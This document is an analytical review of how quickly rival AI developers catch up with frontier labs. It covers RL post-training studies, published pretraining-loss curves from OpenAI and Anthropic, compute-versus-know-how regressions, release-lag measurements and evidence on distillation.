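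A competing explanation is that the clipping rule in algorithms such as GRPO may favour answers that the model already finds likely. For Qwen, those include solving mathematics problems in the style of computer code, which works well. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and report that random rewards also improve strong models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the studies used different problems, answer-length limits and learning rates, which makes their results hard to compare.

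*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) controls for much of this by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The two versions still ended up with different results. Luck in which answers got rewarded cannot explain the difference, so it must come from the models' starting weights.

These findings weaken some of the evidence from the reproductions, most of which used Qwen and tested it on problems older than the model. A large gain on MATH-500 may reflect memorization or formatting. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's score of 36.0% on AIME 2025 is more convincing because that competition took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5.

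### Evidence that longer training adds new abilities

Several researchers dispute the claim that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model can already do. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in ProRL that prolonged training can let a model solve problems its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that introduces problems in a planned order.

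Zeng and colleagues report the most direct counterexample. On AIME 2024 and another mathematics competition, their trained Mistral-Small-24B scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 128. Yue and colleagues had tested other models from the same project, trained with the same recipe, and found that the base models overtook them as k increased.

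The different base models are probably part of the reason. Qwen2.5 already reasoned at length before post-training, so post-training had less to add, whereas Mistral's behavior changed a great deal. The tests also allowed different numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 at each AIME problem, while the Mistral test stopped at 128, and Mistral's base model might have caught up with more.

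The length of training matters because rare solutions take time to find. Suppose a base model solves each of 8,000 hard problems once in 10,000 attempts. If it tries each problem 16 times, it will solve about 13 of them in one pass, and training can build on those successes. If it succeeds only once in 10 million attempts, it will probably solve none, even after many passes. A longer run, more attempts per problem or easier problems at the start can each help the model find rare solutions. Yue and colleagues saw a hint of this when they raised the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32. The change slightly improved pass@k but did not close the gap with the base model.

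The two camps also use different standards for a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could never solve the problem, however many times it tried. By that standard, reinforcement learning may add almost nothing, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. But raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in two is as useful as a new ability to anyone who has to pay for the attempts.

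Two reviews reach a middle position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise finds that the limit on what training can add depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. To get a clearer answer, researchers need to know exactly what the base model learned in pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* takes this approach, but it requires models built for the experiment instead of commercial ones.

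### What a rival needs besides the recipe

The experiments explain how a public training recipe can spread quickly and still leave some companies with worse models than others. A company with a weak base model can follow DeepSeek's instructions and still get a weak reasoning model. This largely holds even if reinforcement learning can create new abilities, as some results suggest, because a better base model gives it more successes to build on from the start.

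But rivals do not have to pretrain the base themselves. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of base models, and nearly all the reproductions started from published weights. Anyone with the roughly 147,000 GPU-hours that R1's training added could have applied the recipe to V3's base instead of a small Qwen model. Open-weight bases thus set a minimum for what a competent follower can achieve. As long as the best of them remain behind the leading developers' private bases, a follower who adds the same reasoning training should remain behind too.

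It is uncertain how far behind a follower would be, because most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scales this kind of training to a trillion parameters, is an exception. Larger base models may occasionally solve a wider range of problems, giving reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reinforce. The experiments also mostly covered mathematics and programming. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions. For those questions, a follower would depend even more on the quality of its base model.

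## Developers' measurements of pretraining loss

Outsiders had little direct evidence of how quickly pretraining was improving at the leading companies until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and he acknowledged that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December.

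### How loss separates pretraining from later gains

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

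loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ given the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss is (0.693 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 3 ≈ 0.92, the same as if it had given each correct token a probability of about 40%. This average is also called log-perplexity.

Developers measure loss on the base model, so post-training cannot affect it. Anthropic's post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning in particular. Letting a model reason at length does not lower its perplexity either, according to the summary of OpenAI's post in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). If a company's models get much better at solving problems while the loss of its base models stays the same, the improvement must come from something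 other than better next-token prediction.

### OpenAI's series

OpenAI scored 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. A model might do well on public text just because it had memorised it. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI discussion of that model, quotes a participant who called the internal codebase "a very good held out" because it has never been public.

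GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. An unreleased model from the same month had a loss of 0.732. On average, GPT-4o assigned the correct token a probability of about 40% and Astra about 47%.

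Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, nine months of the recent progress would have taken more than five years.

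METR now puts the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A straight line fits the earlier period poorly, because about 0.08 of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and very little in the following years.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

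Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version. The table lists scores from both versions alongside the losses on OpenAI's code.

| Model | Loss | Index, Anthropic's version | Index, Epoch AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
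| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's own test text, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

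These figures help explain why DeepSeek could follow o1 so quickly. Most of OpenAI's improvement over its earlier models came from post-training, and its base models had barely improved since GPT-4. DeepSeek had the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3 to catch up with those base models. It had done so by Epoch AI's scores, which were 133.1 for V3 and 129.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek then only had to add reasoning training, which brought R1 to 139.7, three points below o1.

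### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss fell more steadily. The table gives the values 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, including values for three models Anthropic has used only internally.

| Date | Released models | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1: 0.313 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus: 0.295 | |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet: 0.279 | |
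| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.250 | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 0.250 | |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.248 | 0.238 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 0.243 | 0.231 |
| November 2026 | | 0.225 |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model when Kaplan wrote, had a loss of 0.237. The trend in loss across Anthropic's released models has no break as sharp as OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by another 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which is at most about one and a half times the earlier rate. The loss of Anthropic's internal models fell faster, by 0.013 between August and November alone. Techkoll reports that METR also thinks Anthropic's loss has been falling faster in 2026, but finds this less clear than for OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had never levelled off as much.

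The two series of losses are not comparable, because each company measured its models on different text. Fable 5.2 and Astra have close scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, at 179.4 and 176.4, even though Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 is far lower than Astra's 0.761. The index comparison slightly favours Claude, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested the publicly available versions of OpenAI's models.

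### Whether OpenAI's acceleration is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same text. The sample could still be unrepresentative, for instance if it contained a lot of the kind of code at which recent models had improved most.

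Ord has also objected that OpenAI tests only on code. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall much faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He took the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models and measured their loss on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and using one kind instead of another hardly changed his conclusions. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, though OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the open developers did.

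Another problem is that losses measured with different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, are not directly comparable. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for the change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, and each is harder to predict. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to 225. The loss is 0.90 if the passage is divided into 250 tokens and 1.00 if it is divided into 225, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. The switch could therefore have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It cannot explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

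Developers can also change a model's loss without changing how good the finished product is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining and whether the developer trains for objectives besides predicting the next token. Such choices could account for small differences between neighbouring models. They are less likely to explain the fall of 0.14 from o3 to Astra, which was spread over several releases.

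### How much the lower loss adds to ability

METR has found no sudden improvement in ability, on either Epoch AI's index or its own, to match the sudden improvement in pretraining. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's models gained about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, when pretraining loss did not change, and about 17 points a year between o3 and Astra, a period that includes the entire recent fall in loss.

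On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026. If so, pretraining replaced a source of progress that was slowing down, and a rival that copied only the post-training would now fall behind.

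Ivanov's study roughly estimates how much each contributes. He used a linear regression to predict a model's index score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for tokenizer differences. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress came without lower loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The rest accompanied better base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and lower loss evidently accounted for a much smaller share of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

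### Explanations for the acceleration

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the acceleration to problems that OpenAI had already acknowledged or that outsiders had widely reported. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the problems were fixed, OpenAI could apply that backlog of ideas and also make use of the chips it had accumulated. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left time for another run of the largest size, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

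At Anthropic, better algorithms seem to have mattered more than larger training runs. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capability, and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心. Some of those models were the most capable of their time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 30 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 but less than a third of what 100,000 H100s could do in 100 days, so the size of a company's data centres can be a misleading guide to the size of its training runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

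AI models may also have sped up the research. OpenAI's post only weakly supports this explanation of the 2026 figures. It raises the possibility of a surge in pretraining advances, comparable to what AI has done in mathematics, but in 2027 at the earliest. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, is sceptical of similar claims about Anthropic. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first speedup, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Adopting it later could explain a rise in the index but not a fall in pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect.

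How hard the new base models are to copy depends on which explanation is right. If OpenAI mostly used more compute, rivals need enough chips to do the same. If it found better algorithms, rivals could use less compute, but they would first have to learn methods that a model's answers rarely reveal. If the gains came from a backlog of research, the backlog would eventually run out and rivals would have a chance to catch up. But if AI models are doing much of the research, a company with better models can keep extending its lead.

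### The missing comparison with open models

Outsiders cannot yet tell how far behind the best Chinese and open base models are on this measure. Anyone with enough hardware can calculate the loss of a published base model, as Ivanov did, but only on text they have. OpenAI's code is private, and the leading companies do not give outsiders access to their current base models, so outsiders cannot test both groups on the same text. Ivanov's sample also stops at one trillion parameters. It omits DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not fit on his machine, and the larger Kimi K3. OpenAI could measure the loss of any downloadable base model on its own code, but its published series covers only its own models.

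Index scores are no substitute for loss measurements, because rivals have so far caught up mainly with models whose base was not much better than GPT-4.5's. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index in July 2026, 84 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that GPT-5.5's loss was similar to that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's base models came after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra had been public for less than three weeks when Anthropic published its curve. R1 is weak evidence of how long a rival would need to match Astra, because DeepSeek never had to catch up with base models improving this fast.

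## Statistical studies of compute, know-how and lag

Outsiders have benchmark scores for hundreds of finished models, though they cannot directly compare the leading companies' base models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson used such scores in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) to estimate how much developers gain from compute and how much from know-how. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier and that developers without enough of it are likely to fall behind. Yet companies with a fraction of the leaders' compute keep releasing models as good as the leaders' were a few months earlier.

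### Separating compute from know-how

The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Mertens and colleagues adjust each score, y, for guessing and convert it to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 73% has log-odds of about 1. They then fit this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

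The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better one company's models score than others with the same compute and date. It may come from better data or engineering, or from using a stronger model as a teacher. The remainder is whatever sets a model apart from others by the same developer.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. This also lets us express gains in know-how as equivalent increases in compute. The period effect is 0.69 higher for the last nine months of the data than for the first year, so a developer in the first year would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69 / 0.79)) to get the same score as one in the last nine months.

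| Comparison | Equivalent difference in compute |
|---|---|
| Last period against first, for the whole field | 7.5-fold |
| DeepSeek against small developers | 2.3-fold |
| Most efficient developer against small developers | 61-fold |
| A developer's efficient models (90th percentile) against its inefficient ones (10th) | 41-fold |

The last row suggests that developers cannot apply their know-how reliably, because the same developer gets very different results from the same compute. Some of the spread may reflect specialisation. On a mathematics benchmark, the difference within developers rises to 186-fold and the gain from shared progress to 11-fold.

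Know-how matters most for small models. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% after about 10²³·¹ FLOP of training, while Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and Nvidia's own methods contributed about equally to this reduction in compute. With small developers included, the reduction is about 8,000-fold. However, the study counts only the compute used to train each model itself, and leaves out the compute used to train any larger model that served as its teacher.

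### How secure the frontier result is

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The 80–90% figure comes from a separate calculation for the best model in each period. Compute accounts for 77% of the score of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the score of the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A general claim about the frontier therefore depends heavily on two models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for GPT-4.5.

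Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for closed models, and their figure for GPT-4.5, 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), is probably much too high. It is 11 times what 100,000 H100s could do in 100 days and eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, more than four months after GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also scored well below what the equation predicts for that much compute, as one would expect if the estimate were inflated. If the true figure were a tenth as large, 0.79 of the log-odds credited to compute would be due to something else.

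As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model in the last period, and compute still made the largest contribution. But they put V3's training compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which matches a count of all its parameters. Only the active parameters should be counted, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as in Epoch AI's data.

With the corrected count, V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, not almost 80 times. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that explains about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise between the two models, so most of the improvement would have come from better methods. This correction is rough because fixing the count would also change the fitted equation and make DeepSeek look more efficient than the table suggests.

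The formula leaves out most of the compute used for reinforcement learning, which developers have since greatly increased. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on the compute those models use while answering. Including them lowered the estimated contribution of compute to progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. The 809 models also represent far fewer pretraining runs, since 770 of the entries on the study's main leaderboard are versions of 211 base models.

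The study is good evidence that the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls quickly. It is weaker evidence on how much compute contributes at the frontier, and it provides little information about models released after early 2025.

### Lags at release

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay directly using the Progress Index, a continuous scale of ability launched in October by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well and the day the open model's weights became public.

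| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Llama 3.1 405B owed more to pretraining than R1 did, but its lag is shorter because Raschka's method matches it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 71 days earlier, and not with GPT-4, from 16 months earlier. Llama had passed GPT-4 on this index, so the lag leaves out the time Meta spent catching up with GPT-4. The shorter lag therefore does not necessarily contradict the view that pretraining takes longer to copy.

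The 71 days between the releases of GPT-4o and Meta's model don't measure copying time either, because the two companies developed their models in parallel. Pretraining alone would have taken Meta about 67 days without any faults, so it must have planned the model, and probably begun training it, before GPT-4o came out. R1's 130 days have a similar weakness, since DeepSeek already had much of its method.

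The 64-day lag runs to 4 November 2026, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had already offered the model to customers in October, and measuring to that first offer would give a shorter lag. The October date is better for judging how quickly Moonshot caught up, though everyone else could not use the model freely until the weights were released.

Measuring lag at release also makes followers look closest, because the lag then grows until the next open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was the best American open-weight model and was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of the world's largest data centre operators, so access to chips alone evidently does not determine which follower is closest.

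### Averages over many releases

Epoch AI averages the gap between open-weight and closed models over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of a single date. Its capabilities index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On average, the best open-weight model was four months and 8 index points behind the best closed one. Epoch AI's earlier averages, for January 2023 to October 2025, were three months and about 7 points.

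The four-month estimate is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher raises the average lag to six months. Six months fits the other results better, because the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it takes almost seven months to gain 8 points.

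Chinese models have also trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Chinese and open-weight models overlap only partly, because the American companies Meta and Amazon have released weights and some Chinese companies have kept theirs private.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 report that put open models about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, and an October analysis that put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The British government's AI institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

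### Larger gaps on harder tests

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores, and replaces the tests as models improve. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model 55 points and fourth place on the previous version, where the gap between open and closed models was 3 points. On version 5, introduced on 27 October, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The change of tests had widened the gap from 3 points to 12. The best model whose weights anyone could already download scored 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

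New American models then widened the gap further. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that in early December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, scored 47 and ranked 12th. 祁, who runs an AI company, accepts that the new tests explain part of the drop but thinks they reveal weaknesses the old ones missed.

Points on the new and old versions are not equivalent, so K3.1 Pro did not suddenly fall four times as far behind. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions, which widens the score gaps between the strongest models. For example, it dropped 30 of the 70 questions in a physics test because seven frontier models had answered them correctly on every attempt. On the remaining 40, K3.1 Pro scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72%.

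Keeping test questions or answers secret may also affect the measured lag. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the new index, and a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

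But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. K3.1 Pro's widest gaps were on HLE-Diamond, which has expert questions (37% to 68%), and Terminal-Bench-Science, which has research tasks (34% to 63%). Neither is among the index's private tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. K3.1 Pro came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Moonshot seems to have matched the leaders at some kinds of work but not others, so the average depends on which tests an index includes.

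In their own comparisons, developers favour tests on which their models do well. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

### Why a large compute deficit can mean a short lag

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months and American compute at roughly seven times China's. These figures conflict with the idea that compute is important only if a sevenfold advantage should last for years, which depends on how quickly compute requirements change.

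Call a developer's compute multiplied by its efficiency its effective compute. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The 7.5-fold gain in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found took about 20 months, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, which is about 3.5-fold a year. Together these make effective compute grow about 11.5-fold a year. If a follower has the same growth and the same methods but less compute, its lag is:

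lag in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The table applies this formula to three estimates of the American advantage. The last column shows what would happen if growth slowed to fourfold a year.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lag at 11.5-fold growth | Lag at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 6 months | 11 months |
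| 7 times | 10 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 20 months |

Compute can therefore largely determine who leads while the followers stay less than a year behind. The short lags of recent years partly reflect the industry's rapid growth, and the same compute deficit would produce a longer lag if that growth slowed. The calculation assumes that both companies put the same share of their compute into their best model and that followers learn new methods immediately. It is too simple to predict a particular release, but it shows that a difference in compute can explain a lag of six to 11 months.

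Some followers have caught up faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. With about one-eleventh of the compute, Moonshot should have needed about a year to match GPT-5. It released K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and the model scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. K2.5 also scored about as well as Grok 4, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates took 86 times as much compute.

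Moonshot may have trained its model more efficiently than OpenAI and xAI did, and it may also have had help. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those built with domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. The more a follower's progress depends on outside sources like these, the more its lag would grow if it lost access to them.

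Moonshot's lag may look unexpectedly short partly because of how it was measured. Lags measured on public and private tests differ by about four months. If K2.5 did unusually well on public tests, that difference is enough to account for most of the gap between Moonshot's lag and the longer one the formula predicts.

All of these studies also leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies may hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same pretraining loss as Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November. If loss is a fair guide here, Anthropic was about three months ahead of its own public models. Adding three months to K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would roughly double it, although Moonshot may have unreleased models too.

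### Equal lags and unequal gaps

A follower can stay the same length of time behind a leader while the gap in ability grows. Suppose a leader's index score rises by 6 points in one year, 14 in the next and 28 in the third, at a steady rate within each year, and a follower always scores what the leader scored six months earlier. The follower is then 3 points behind at the end of the first year, 7 at the end of the second and 14 at the end of the third.

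| End of | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 106 | 103 | 6 months | 3 points |
| Year 2 | 120 | 113 | 6 months | 7 points |
| Year 3 | 148 | 134 | 6 months | 14 points |

The follower's time lag never grows, but the gap in scores more than quadruples. The scores are invented, though the first two rates are the ones Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models and for the frontier since o1-preview.

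Raschka's figures show the same effect. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had a Progress Index score of 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon Ergo had 323. K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days corresponded to 31 points. Ergo was another 84 days behind but only 14 points lower. The frontier had recently been rising about twice as fast as before, so each day of lag corresponded to a larger gap in ability.

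A model with a small lag can also score far below the leader if several models lie between them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the then-current Intelligence Index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

Index points may understate the practical difference between models. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. If that relationship held in the invented example, the leader could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower's at the end of the first year and about seven times as long at the end of the third. Stealing the leader's model would save the follower six months on either date, but the follower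 would gain far more ability by stealing it at the end of the third year.

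## Evidence on copying through model outputs

A rival that trains on a leading model's outputs, a method called distillation, can match that model sooner than one that works independently, so the release lags of recent years may be shorter than an independent rebuild would take. Experiments show that distillation cheaply transfers reasoning to a good base model. It is much less clear how far Chinese developers have relied on it, because most of the evidence comes from American companies that compete with them.

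### What a student model can learn from outputs

The distiller usually collects text from the teacher and fine-tunes the student to predict it, minimising the same loss as in pretraining. An outsider sees only the tokens the teacher chose. If the teacher would continue a partial solution with "check" 60% of the time and "therefore" 40%, a developer distilling its own model can train the student on both probabilities at once, while an outsider needs many more examples to learn how often the teacher uses each word.

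How much the student learns also depends on what the text contains. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which reveals almost nothing about how to solve it. The distiller can still use the number to check the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, but then has to use compute to generate all those attempts. The teacher's full reasoning shows every step, including the mistakes and how the teacher corrected them. Hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, therefore makes distillation harder, and Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning for this purpose. Distillers can instead train on the explanations that a model writes for its users, but these usually leave out the false starts.

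Records of tool use are harder to hide. They list an agent's commands, the results and what the agent did next. The commands often run on the customer's own computer, so the customer has to see them. A distiller can also use the teacher model to write new tasks or grade the student model's answers. That would supply some of the training tasks and graders that a rival cannot get from published methods.

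### R1's distilled models and s1

*DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced while making R1. The fine-tuned copy did better on every test.

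| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The comparison leaves out the cost of developing R1, the teacher model. A company that distils someone else's model doesn't bear that cost. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

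In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solve them through an API that returned the model's reasoning. They discarded the questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, then chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours.

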